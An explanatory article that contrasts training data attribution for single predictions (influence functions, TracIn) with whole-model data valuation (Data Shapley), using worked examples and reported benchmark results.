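# Explaining one prediction by its training data and valuing training data for the whole model

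## What is the difference between explaining a prediction and valuing a training example?

Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on one output of a machine learning model, while data valuation scores each example by its contribution to the model's overall performance. The two share most of their mathematics and much of their vocabulary, so people easily take a score built for one and use it for the other.

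Suppose a company runs a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and fish, and licenses its training photographs from outside suppliers. The classifier labels a picture of a clownfish "dog", and the company wants to know which training photographs led to that mistake. The licences are also coming up for renewal, so the company needs to decide which photographs are worth keeping and what to pay for them. It could try to answer either question by ranking the training photographs from good to bad, but a ranking that answers one question can be badly wrong for the other.

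### Training sets, losses and utility functions

The *training set*, D, is the collection of all *training examples*, which here are labelled photographs. A *learning algorithm* turns a training set, or any subset of one, into a model. A *test prediction* is the model's output for one input outside the training set, such as the clownfish. Its *loss* is a number that measures how wrong that output is. The loss is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its confidence in the right label and large when it confidently picks the wrong one. To judge the whole model, the owner needs a *validation set* of held-out labelled photographs and an overall measure such as accuracy, the share of those photographs that the model labels correctly.

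A *utility function* gives every subset S of the training data a number that measures how well a model trained on S performs. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, write it as U(S) = U_m(A(S)), where A is the learning algorithm and U_m is the performance measure. The measure can cover many inputs or just one. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, use both accuracy over a whole validation set and correctness on a single validation example. The same definition can therefore be used for both the owner's question about the clownfish and the question about the licences, depending on the choice of U_m.

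Ghorbani and Zou (2019) stress in *What is your data worth?* that a piece of data has no universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. A photograph may be very valuable for training a logistic regression but much less so for a neural network, and a tenth near-identical photograph of a goldfish is presumably worth less than the first.

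### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct way to find out what a photograph does is to take it away and train again. For one test input t, the *leave-one-out effect* of training example i is

effect of i on t = L(t; D without i) − L(t; D)

where L(t; S) is the loss on t after training on S. For overall performance it is

effect of i on U = U(D) − U(D without i)

The two formulas subtract in opposite directions because loss should be low and accuracy should be high. In both formulas, and in every score from here on, **a positive number means that the example helps**. The formula for U is one case of a *marginal contribution*, the change in utility when an example is added to a given subset of the others. In the leave-one-out case, that subset is the rest of the training set.

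One training photograph shows a ginger terrier in front of blue water. The loss on the clownfish is 1.10 with the terrier in the training set and 0.50 without it. A loss of 0.50 is low enough for a two-label classifier to predict "fish". The terrier's effect on the clownfish is 0.50 − 1.10 = −0.60, so it made that prediction worse. On a validation set of 1,000 photographs, the model gets 912 right with the terrier in training and 910 right without it. The effect on accuracy is 0.912 − 0.910 = +0.002, so the terrier helps overall. That net gain of two photographs could come from three predictions becoming right and one becoming wrong, or from forty becoming right and thirty-eight becoming wrong.

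Papers use different sign conventions, so it helps to check which one a paper follows. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the convention above and call helpful examples "proponents" and harmful ones "opponents". Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define influence as the change in loss when an example gets slightly more weight, so a helpful example has a negative score. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, describe a positive score in one place as reinforcing the model's behaviour and in another as marking a helpful example. These descriptions agree only when the model is right. When it is wrong, an example can reinforce the model's behaviour and still be harmful, as the terrier does by reinforcing the answer "dog" for the clownfish. Under the convention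 used here, the examples most responsible for an error have the most negative scores.

Leave-one-out effects are easy to understand but take a lot of computation. A training set of n examples needs n + 1 rounds of training, one on everything and one for each omission. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that whoever stores those n + 1 models can then score any new test input by running it through them. So the owner could answer both questions from the same models. One problem is that training involves chance, through the random starting point and the order of the data, and the difference between two runs may reflect that chance more than the missing photograph. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that halving the error on a single effect takes about four times as many trained models. Another problem is that the remaining data can make up for the missing example, a limitation that *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*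 (2026), a paper on pruning training sets, also raises. If a supplier sold the company two almost identical photographs of terriers, removing either one alone may change very little.

### The effect table

The effects on single predictions can be arranged in a table, with one row for each test prediction and one column for each training example. Here is a small *effect table* with invented numbers, in units of loss.

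| Test prediction | Terrier by blue water | Goldfish in a bowl | Blurry clownfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish (wrongly labelled "dog") | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Terrier on a beach (right) | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Spaniel in a pool (right) | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| *Mean of the column* | *+0.10* | *+0.10* | *0.00* |

Explaining a prediction means reading along its row. In the clownfish row, the terrier stands out at −0.60, so it is the obvious answer to what led to the mistake. Valuing a training example means summarising its column. The terrier's column averages +0.10, the same as the goldfish's. Deleting the terrier to fix the clownfish would gain 0.60 on that picture but lose 0.90 on the two dogs.

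The blurry clownfish shows the reverse problem. It does more than any other training photograph for the prediction that went wrong, but its column averages zero, so an owner who went by the averages would see no reason to renew its licence. The terrier and the goldfish have the same average, although the goldfish moves every prediction slightly in the right direction and the terrier moves each one by 0.40 or more, once in the wrong direction.

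The mean is the right summary here if the owner measures overall performance by average loss on these three photographs. It would not give the effect on accuracy, because a change in loss alone does not show whether the model's answer changed. A whole-model value is an average of effects on single predictions only under certain conditions.

Researchers already use tables of this kind. ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* describes ModelDiff, a method that builds a table for each of two learning algorithms, recording the effect of every training example on every test example. Researchers then look for patterns that appear in only one of the tables. In one comparison, the patterns suggested that a model trained with image augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures) was relying on webs to recognise spiders. When the researchers added web textures to test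 pictures, that model's predictions shifted far more than the other's. Finding such a pattern requires the whole table, because neither a single row nor the column averages would show it.

### From regression diagnostics to payment for data

Measuring a data point's influence by deleting it is a much older idea than neural networks. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring how far the fitted coefficients move when a point is left out. For linear regression, a formula gives this measure for every point from a single fit, without refitting the model n times. One of Cook's examples used US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest standardised residual, but removing 1951 changed the fit most. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

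That four-page paper already has a counterpart to each of the owner's questions. Cook gave one measure for the whole fit and another for the predicted value at one chosen input, and showed that the second is at most the first multiplied by the number of coefficients. So a data point that barely affects the fit barely affects any prediction. The same isn't true of the averages in the effect table, where the blurry clownfish changes all three predictions but has an average effect of zero. The table's entries have signs and can cancel, whereas Cook's distance is squared, so harm and help both add to it.

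Forty years later, Koh and Liang brought the idea to modern machine learning to explain predictions. They estimated which training examples were "responsible" for a given output using influence functions, which use gradients to approximate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. One of their experiments resembles the clownfish example but uses real data. They trained a model on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 4 children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the 4 remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The 3 who had been readmitted hurt the prediction, while the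 fourth helped it.

That is a very informative row of the effect table. A column summary over a mostly adult validation set would probably have given those four children little prominence.

Data valuation became a field of its own through work on how to pay people for their data. Ghorbani and Zou imagine 1,000 patients who contribute their medical histories to a heart disease model, and ask how to compensate each of them. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with a large US hospital, in which analysts would pay to train models on patients' records and the patients would share the money. Both groups turned to the Shapley value, which averages an example's marginal contribution over random orders of adding the data. Ghorbani and Zou rejected the leave-one-out effect because it fails their conditions for an equitable division. Jia and colleagues observed that influence functions had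 been used to understand models and find errors in datasets but not to value data, and they left open whether influence rankings would be a fair basis for payment. This suggests that both groups saw explaining predictions and valuing data as related but distinct tasks.

### What the names cover

Later papers use the terms more loosely. Hammoudeh and Lowd list "data valuation" and "data attribution" as alternative names for influence analysis. In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues note that "valuation" is more common when the motive is compensation, but they hold that the terms "share the same technical meaning", and they use them interchangeably.

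Authors who distinguish attribution from valuation do so in different ways. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a widely used attribution method, defines attribution as a function that takes one example and returns a score for every training input. These scores form one row of the effect table. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) define it the same way in *dattri*, a software library for attribution. They leave out Data Shapley, but the reason they give is the amount of computation it needs. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* defines valuation as an example's overall impact on performance, which summarizes a column of the table. *f-INE* (2025) uses "attribution" for leave-one-out retraining and "valuation" for Shapley-type averages, so its distinction depends on how the other training data are chosen, not on which output is studied.

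Authors can combine these choices freely. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for the model's confidence in a single prediction, in a setting where customers pay to use a model and the money goes to the data providers. This is attribution under the definition in *TRAK* and valuation under the usage in *f-INE*. It also shows that a company paying data providers may need the rows instead of a column, if it divides the fee for each prediction separately.

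Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey treats the names as synonyms, but it also contains a cleaner distinction, between *pointwise influence*, the effect of one training example on one test prediction, and *joint influence*, its effect on several test inputs taken together. Pointwise influence is a single cell of the effect table. Joint influence covers several cells in one column, and for most methods it is their sum, though according to the survey some estimators are not additive. Those cells can cover the whole validation set or only a subpopulation. For example, the owner of the classifier might want to know which training pictures matter for clownfish in general, rather than for the one clownfish or for all 1,000 validation photographs. The same table contains the numbers for that question, but the owner has to choose which rows to include before adding them up.

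## How is one prediction traced to the training examples behind it?

The surest way to explain the clownfish mistake is to retrain the classifier without each photograph in turn, but few owners have the compute for thousands of training runs, so researchers usually estimate the clownfish's row of the effect table from gradients. *Influence functions* use the gradients of the finished model, while the main alternative, TracIn, adds up gradients from the whole training run.

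### Deriving the influence function

Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its outputs. The *gradient* of a loss lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Here, g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g_t is the gradient of the loss on the test input t, both computed at the trained model's parameters.

Koh and Liang assume that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. They then work out how far those parameters would move if example i had a little extra weight, ε.

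1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average training loss is zero.
2. The extra weight adds ε·g_i to that gradient, so the old parameters are no longer the best ones.
3. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes by about H·Δ. Here H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.
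4. At the new minimum the two terms cancel, so H·Δ + ε·g_i = 0 and Δ = −ε·H⁻¹·g_i.
5. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n. Deleting example i therefore means ε = −1/n, which gives Δ = (1/n)·H⁻¹·g_i.
6. The loss on the test input changes by about g_t·Δ.

The result is the influence-function score:

score of i on t = (1/n) · g_t · H⁻¹ · g_i

It estimates the leave-one-out effect on one prediction, and a positive score means that the example helps.

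The training gradient g_i measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero for every prediction. Badly fitted examples pull hardest, so outliers can dominate a model. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts the pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters change a lot only in directions where the rest of the data barely constrains them. The test gradient g_t then picks out the part of the change that matters for this prediction. If the terrier photograph mostly shifts parameters that don't affect the clownfish prediction, its score for that prediction will be close to zero.

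The Hessian also makes the score hard to compute. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries and is far too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoid this by approximating the product H⁻¹·g_t once for each test input, then multiplying it by the gradient of every training example. Each row of the effect table therefore takes one difficult calculation and n easy ones.

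### A regression with one parameter

Suppose a company predicts the price of a taxi ride by multiplying its length by a single rate, θ, in euros per kilometre. It has four past rides to learn from: 1 km for €2, 1 km for €4, 2 km for €3 and 2 km for €4. The loss on a ride is half the squared error, ½(θ·length − price)². The rate that minimizes the total loss is the sum of length × price divided by the sum of squared lengths, which is 20/10, or €2 per kilometre.

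For this loss the gradient is (θ·length − price)·length, and the Hessian is the average squared length, 10/4 = 2.5. Now take a new ride of 1 km that costs €3. The model predicts €2, so the test gradient is (2 − 3)·1 = −1. The past ride of 2 km for €3 has a gradient of (4 − 3)·2 = 2. Its score for the new ride is

¼ · (−1) · (1/2.5) · 2 = −0.20

so this training example hurts the prediction. To check, delete it and fit the rate again. The rate becomes 14/6, or about €2.33, and the loss on the new ride falls from 0.500 to 0.222. The true leave-one-out effect is −0.278.

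The table gives the same comparison for another past ride, and for a second new ride of 1 km that costs only €1.

| Past ride | New ride at €3: estimate | New ride at €3: true effect | New ride at €1: estimate | New ride at €1: true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km for €4 | +0.20 | +0.247 | −0.20 | −0.198 |
| 2 km for €3 | −0.20 | −0.278 | +0.20 | +0.389 |

The other two past rides lie exactly on the fitted line, so their estimates and their true effects are all zero.

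Every estimate has the right sign, but some are much smaller in size than the true change. This is mainly because the formula keeps the total squared length at 10, while deleting the 2 km ride reduces it to 6. A smaller total makes the rate change more, so it rises by 0.33 rather than the predicted 0.20. Influence functions describe the effect of small changes in an example's weight, so their estimates may differ from the result of full retraining.

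The gap between the estimate and the true effect shrinks as the training set grows. With 100 copies of each past ride, deleting one copy of the 2 km ride for €3 changes the loss on the €3 ride by −0.002006, and the estimate is −0.002000. But deleting all 100 copies still changes the loss by −0.278, while their scores add up to only −0.20. Accurate scores for single examples can therefore give an inaccurate total for a group.

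### Why one example helps here and hurts there

The 2 km ride for €3 cost €1.50 per kilometre, so it lowers the rate. This improves the prediction for a new ride that turns out to be cheap and worsens it for one that turns out to be expensive. The training gradient and the Hessian are the same in both cases. Only the test gradient differs, and its sign determines whether the lower rate helps.

The same thing happens in a network with millions of parameters, though there it is harder to see whether an example helps or hurts a prediction. If the terrier by blue water makes the classifier treat blue water as evidence of a dog, it will help with a spaniel in a pool and hurt with a clownfish. An example can also hurt when it has the same label as the test input. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many training 7s made it less confident about a particular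 test 7. One of them was, to the model, a very different-looking 7, so training on it made the model rate the test image as less like a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula wrongly showed every training 7 as helping.

### Following the training run

Neural networks rarely meet the assumptions behind the formula. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions or be flat in others, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Researchers add a correction to make it invertible, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such corrections shift the score away from the leave-one-out effect.

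Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It doesn't require computing a Hessian or training the model to a minimum of the loss. Training proceeds in small steps, each using one example or a small batch. In its ideal form, TracIn scores example i by adding up how much the loss on the test input fell during each step that used i. If each step uses one example, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in that loss over training.

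Measuring the test loss around every step would mean knowing the test input in advance, so TracIn approximates each fall with gradients:

TracIn score of i on t = sum over the steps s that used i of η_s · g_t(s) · g_i(s)

Here η_s is the learning rate, which sets the size of step s, and both gradients are computed at that step. When a step uses a batch, its contribution is divided by the batch size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on the training example also reduces the loss on the test input, and the contribution is positive. In practice, most users save only a few copies of the model during training and add up the gradient products at those checkpoints. This takes much less computation, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that it may make the estimate less accurate.

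The taxi example shows how TracIn and the influence function measure different things. Suppose the rate is still €1 per kilometre early in training, the learning rate is 0.05, and the next step uses the 2 km ride for €3. The gradient is −2 for both this ride and the new €3 ride, so the contribution is 0.05 · (−2) · (−2) = +0.20, close to the actual fall of 0.195 in the new ride's loss. If the same training ride is used again when the rate has reached €2, its contribution is 0.05 · (−1) · 2 = −0.10.

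So TracIn can assign a positive contribution to a training example that hurts this prediction by the leave-one-out measure. Early in training, the example helps move the rate up from a very poor starting point. But deleting it would improve the final prediction, because the other rides would then move the rate up further.

Garima and colleagues think TracIn has an advantage when the training data contains copies. The leave-one-out effect can miss a pair of near-identical photographs, whereas TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it. In their main test, they used TracIn to look for wrong labels. They mislabeled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while influence functions found less than 50%. This result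 is useful for cleaning data, but it is weak evidence that TracIn can explain predictions, because the test didn't check any score against the prediction on a new input.

### What a score entitles its user to claim

Suppose the terrier has a score of −0.60 for the clownfish. The owner can claim that giving the terrier less weight, while keeping the rest of the training set the same, would lower the loss on the clownfish picture. The claim doesn't apply to another clownfish picture, which has a different gradient. It may also no longer hold if the company buys a second, nearly identical terrier photograph, because the Hessian and the parameters would change. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the model architecture, the training algorithm and even the random seed can change an example's influence considerably, although the usual notation omits them.

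A score's meaning also depends on which label the loss uses. The scores above use the true label, "fish". *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the label that a text classifier chose, so a positive score there means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in that label, even if it is wrong.

Because training involves randomness, the claim can concern either this particular model or models trained in the same way. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that the two need different measurements. Someone investigating a deployed classifier usually wants to know what that model would have done without the terrier, given the same starting point and the same order of data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix both, so that any change in the output must come from the data, and then compute the influence function exactly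 by differentiating through every step of training. They tested this method by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retraining, and comparing predicted with actual losses. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

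That is a large improvement, but removing hundreds of examples at once is a different test from removing one. Measuring the average effect over many random seeds takes far more training. *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 language model 2,550 times, with 51 runs for each of 50 seeds, to measure the effects of just 50 training passages.

### How well do the scores match actual removal?

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested scores computed by following the training run. Unlike TracIn, these scores also account for how later steps may partly undo or amplify an example's effect. To find the true effect, the researchers dropped a single example from the training step that used it, replayed the rest of the run, and measured the loss on held-out inputs.

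Much of the error came from assuming the wrong training algorithm. Earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW. For GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate they tried, it raised the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing training examples from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

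The learning rate mattered just as much. The improved score for Llama reached only 0.28 when the rate was twelve times higher. For a small image network trained on handwritten digits, it fell from 0.79 to 0.09 when the rate was a hundred times higher. Each training step adds a small error to the estimate, and larger steps add larger errors. These errors build up as training continues, so scores are more reliable for examples that the model saw near the end. Deng and colleagues offer a way to estimate each example's error without retraining, which could help an owner decide which scores to distrust. In their digit experiments, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors.

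In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of comparison to a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained three existing language models further on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, removed 50 of the passages one at a time, and measured the change in loss on 64 others. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the true effects. EK-FAC is an influence function that uses a compressed approximation of the Hessian, and TrackStar compares compressed gradients after a simpler correction for curvature.

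| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW score, on a sample of parameters | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

On GPT-2, using all the parameters raised the AdamW score's correlation to 0.85 but took 1,137 seconds instead of 28, and on the two larger models it ran out of memory. A correlation of 0.6 is high enough to produce a useful shortlist of passages to check, but not to tell which of two similarly ranked passages mattered more. The tests also used only 16 training steps and a low learning rate, the conditions in which Deng and colleagues found such scores most accurate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the scores would work for a prediction that depends on something the model learned early in months of pretraining.

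### Do the top-ranked examples contain the relevant content?

Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained them again after removing every sentence they could find with a given grammatical construction. They did the same with sentences relevant to particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which gave them good reason to think the removed sentences mattered. For each question, they ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten were of the kind that had been removed.

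With the best method for each case, the share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on the reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

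A low share doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues consider this partly reasonable, because sentences with one name are far more common and can teach a model which answers are likely in general. A sentence about Warsaw that never mentions Poland might have helped the model predict that Warsaw is Poland's capital, but it would be a poor citation for that claim. Influence scores therefore may not find sources for a fact.

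Planting an error in the training data makes it clearer which examples an attribution method should find. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) stamped a small black-and-white pattern on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images a wrong label. The model learned to make the same mistake on other images with the pattern. Each such mistake was caused by 50 training images. The EK-FAC influence function placed about 3 of them in its top 50, and TRAK, another gradient method, did no better than chance. A simpler method, which looks for training images that the network represents similarly to the misclassified image, found 49.

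Tailor and colleagues' own method found essentially all 50. It uses a statistical approximation of the network to score a group of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about one output without them. The score accounts for overlap between examples, but for a single example it has no sign, so it cannot show whether the example helped or hurt. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) also found that gradient attribution was no better than simpler measures, including similarity, at finding planted examples.

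One likely reason the influence functions did poorly is that the model learns the same pattern from all 50 images. Deleting any one of them leaves 49 others, so the model would probably still make the same mistake. A near-zero score for each image could then be a correct estimate of its leave-one-out effect, even though the 50 together caused the error.

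## How is a training example valued for the whole model?

Leave-one-out effects can miss overlapping examples, such as the 50 planted images, which is also a problem when valuing data for the whole model. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, calculated leave-one-out values for a small dataset and found that only three training examples had nonzero values. After they copied every example once, every value was zero. By that measure, two suppliers who sold the company the same photographs would both earn nothing, even if the classifier depended heavily on them.

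The usual remedy is to measure what an example adds to many different subsets of the training data, including subsets without its copies, and average the results. The most common such average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Ghorbani and Zou call its application to training data *Data Shapley*.

### Training as a cooperative game

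In a cooperative game, players can form any group, and each group earns a payoff. Here the players are training examples, and the payoff of a group S is its utility U(S), the validation performance of a model trained on S alone. A player can also be a whole dataset, such as one supplier's photographs or one hospital's records.

The Shapley value of example i in a training set of n examples is

value of i = (1/n) · sum over all subsets S without i of [U(S with i) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

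where |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size among the other n−1 examples. So the formula averages the marginal contributions of i within each subset size, and then averages over the n sizes from 0 to n−1.

The result equals the average change in utility from adding example i, over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time.

Suppose the company has only three training photographs, two of very similar terriers and one of a goldfish. Half of the validation photographs show dogs. With no training data, the classifier guesses and gets 50% right. A classifier trained only on terriers labels everything a dog, so it also gets 50%. One trained only on the goldfish gets 50% too. Training on one terrier and the goldfish gives 80%, and training on all three photographs gives 83%. The photographs can be added to the training set in six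 orders, and the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each photograph contributes when it is added.

| Order of arrival | First terrier | Second terrier | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First terrier, second terrier, goldfish | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| First terrier, goldfish, second terrier | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Second terrier, first terrier, goldfish | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Second terrier, goldfish, first terrier | 3 | 0 | 30 |
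| Goldfish, first terrier, second terrier | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Goldfish, second terrier, first terrier | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| *Average (Shapley value)* | *6* | *6* | *21* |

The leave-one-out effects are 3, 3 and 33. Each terrier's Shapley value is higher than its leave-one-out effect because it also counts the orders in which the terrier comes after the goldfish but before its near-copy, where it adds 30 points.

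### Four axioms and a payment

The case for the Shapley value rests on four conditions, or axioms. It is the only rule that meets all of them.

- *Null player*: an example that changes nothing, whichever subset it joins, has a value of zero. This is a strict test. A photograph that makes no difference to the full training set may still help a model trained on two or three others, and then it has some value.
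- *Symmetry*: if two examples make the same difference to every subset, they have the same value. Exact copies are therefore worth the same, whoever supplied them.
- *Linearity*: if the utility is a sum of several measures, an example's value is the sum of its values for each measure. So it is possible to value a photograph for one validation input at a time and combine the results.
- *Efficiency*: the values of all the examples add up to U(D) − U(no data), the whole improvement that the training set brings. In the example, 6 + 6 + 21 = 33.

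Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three and state that these determine the formula up to a constant. That can't be right, because Zhang and colleagues note that the Banzhaf value, a different average that gives every subset equal weight, also satisfies those three. Efficiency is also needed to single out the Shapley value.

Efficiency is also useful for dividing a payment. Suppose a customer pays the company €10 for every percentage point above guessing, or €330 in all. Shapley values divide this into €60 for each terrier and €210 for the goldfish. Paying for leave-one-out effects at the same rate would cost €30 + €30 + €330 = €390, more than the customer paid. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, adopted the Shapley value partly because it divides the full amount among the sellers of the data. Efficiency matters less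 to someone who only wants to rank examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that cleaning a dataset depends on the order of the values, not their exact size.

Paying all the money for the data may seem odd, since somebody also had to design and train the model. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, make this objection and extend the Shapley value to give the learning algorithm a share. Jia and colleagues similarly add the analyst who trains the model as another player, and no group earns anything without the analyst. In the example with three photographs, the analyst's value is 13.25 of the 33 points, so the analyst would get €132.50 of the €330, leaving €197.50 for the photographs.

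The payment for one photograph also depends on what other people supply. If the company had only the first terrier and the goldfish, each would be worth 15 points. Adding the second terrier lowers the first terrier's value to 6 and raises the goldfish's to 21. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) treats this as fair, holding that a source should earn less if its data are redundant. But the supplier of the first terrier loses more than half of the payment without having done anything differently.

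The value of one owner's data also falls as more owners join. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) proves that it falls roughly in proportion to log(I)/I, where I is the number of owners, assuming that the utility changes smoothly with the mix of data and that the other owners come from a common population. By the paper's formula, going from 10 owners to 1,000 cuts a typical value to about one thirty-eighth.

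Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly according to their Data Shapley values, because the values leave out factors such as privacy and people's personal connection to their data.

### Sampling random orders

Three photographs have only eight subsets, but a thousand have 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values from a sample of random orders. Their method, *truncated Monte Carlo Shapley*, works as follows.

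1. Shuffle the training examples.
2. Add them one at a time in that order, retraining the model after each addition and measuring its validation performance.
3. Credit each example with the change that followed its arrival.
4. Stop once the performance is within a chosen tolerance of what the full training set achieves, and credit the remaining examples with zero.
5. Repeat with new shuffles until each example's average settles.

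Stopping early makes sense because examples added late usually change little, and a finite validation set can't measure very small changes reliably. But it introduces some bias. In the example with three photographs, a tolerance of 4 points would end the process at 80%, and each terrier's value would fall from 6 to 5.

The number of training runs is still the main obstacle. Jia and colleagues show that r²/(2ε²) · log(2n/δ) random orders are enough, where r is the range of possible marginal contributions, ε is the error allowed and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With n = 1,000 examples, r = 1, an error of one percentage point and a 5% risk, the formula gives about 53,000 orders. Without early stopping, each order takes 1,000 training runs, or 53 million in total. This is a worst-case guarantee, and people usually use far fewer orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal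 for pricing language-model data, uses only 64. It also values whole data sources instead of single documents, trains a smaller proxy model, and stores the result for every subset to avoid training on the same one twice.

### The first experiments

In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou tested whether low values could reveal bad data. They gave wrong labels to 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower pictures and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing, then inspected the examples in each dataset in order of value, starting with the lowest. Ranking by Data Shapley found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections in all three datasets. Ranking by leave-one-out effects worked reasonably well for the logistic regression that classified the flowers, but was close to random inspection for the other two models. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish, after adding visual noise to a tenth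 of them. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of the noisy photographs was compared with the clean ones.

Ghorbani and Zou then valued patients in the UK Biobank, a large collection of medical records, for models that predict breast and skin cancer. Each training set had 1,000 patients. Predictions got worse when they removed the most valuable patients first, and better when they removed the least valuable first. They also trained a second model to estimate a patient's value from the patient's record, and used it to pick new patients from a pool of 2,000. Accuracy rose faster than when they added patients at random.

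Nottingham, one of the 22 health centres that had collected the data, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, so dividing a payment strictly by value would have required it to pay. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in the Nottingham data the patients with the disease weren't noticeably older than those without it.

The largest gains came when the training data differed from the data the model would be used on. For a classifier of seven kinds of skin lesion, the researchers collected 1,155 training pictures through Google image search and measured performance on specialist photographs that experts had labelled. They deleted the pictures with negative values, gave more weight to those with high values, and retrained. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. In a similar test, accuracy at recognising gender from faces rose from 84.1% to 91.5% on a set balanced by sex and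 skin colour. Only 21% of the original training pictures showed women, and every picture with a negative value showed a man.

These results show that a small, well-labelled sample can guide the cleaning of a poor training set. They are weaker evidence for the Shapley value in particular. The values were calculated from expert labels that the comparison model never used, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. The image models were also very simple to retrain, because only the last layer of each network was trained.

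### An exact method for nearest neighbours

Sampling is unnecessary for a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which stores its training examples and labels a new photograph according to the K stored photographs most similar to it. Jia and colleagues define the utility for one test input as the number of those K neighbours with the correct label, divided by K. They found that the exact Shapley values can then be computed by ranking the training examples from 1 (most similar to the test input) to n (least similar).

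Let r_i be 1 if example i has the right label for this test input, and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation starts with the farthest example and moves inwards:

value of n = r_n / n

value of i = value of (i+1) + (r_i − r_(i+1))/K · min(K, i)/i

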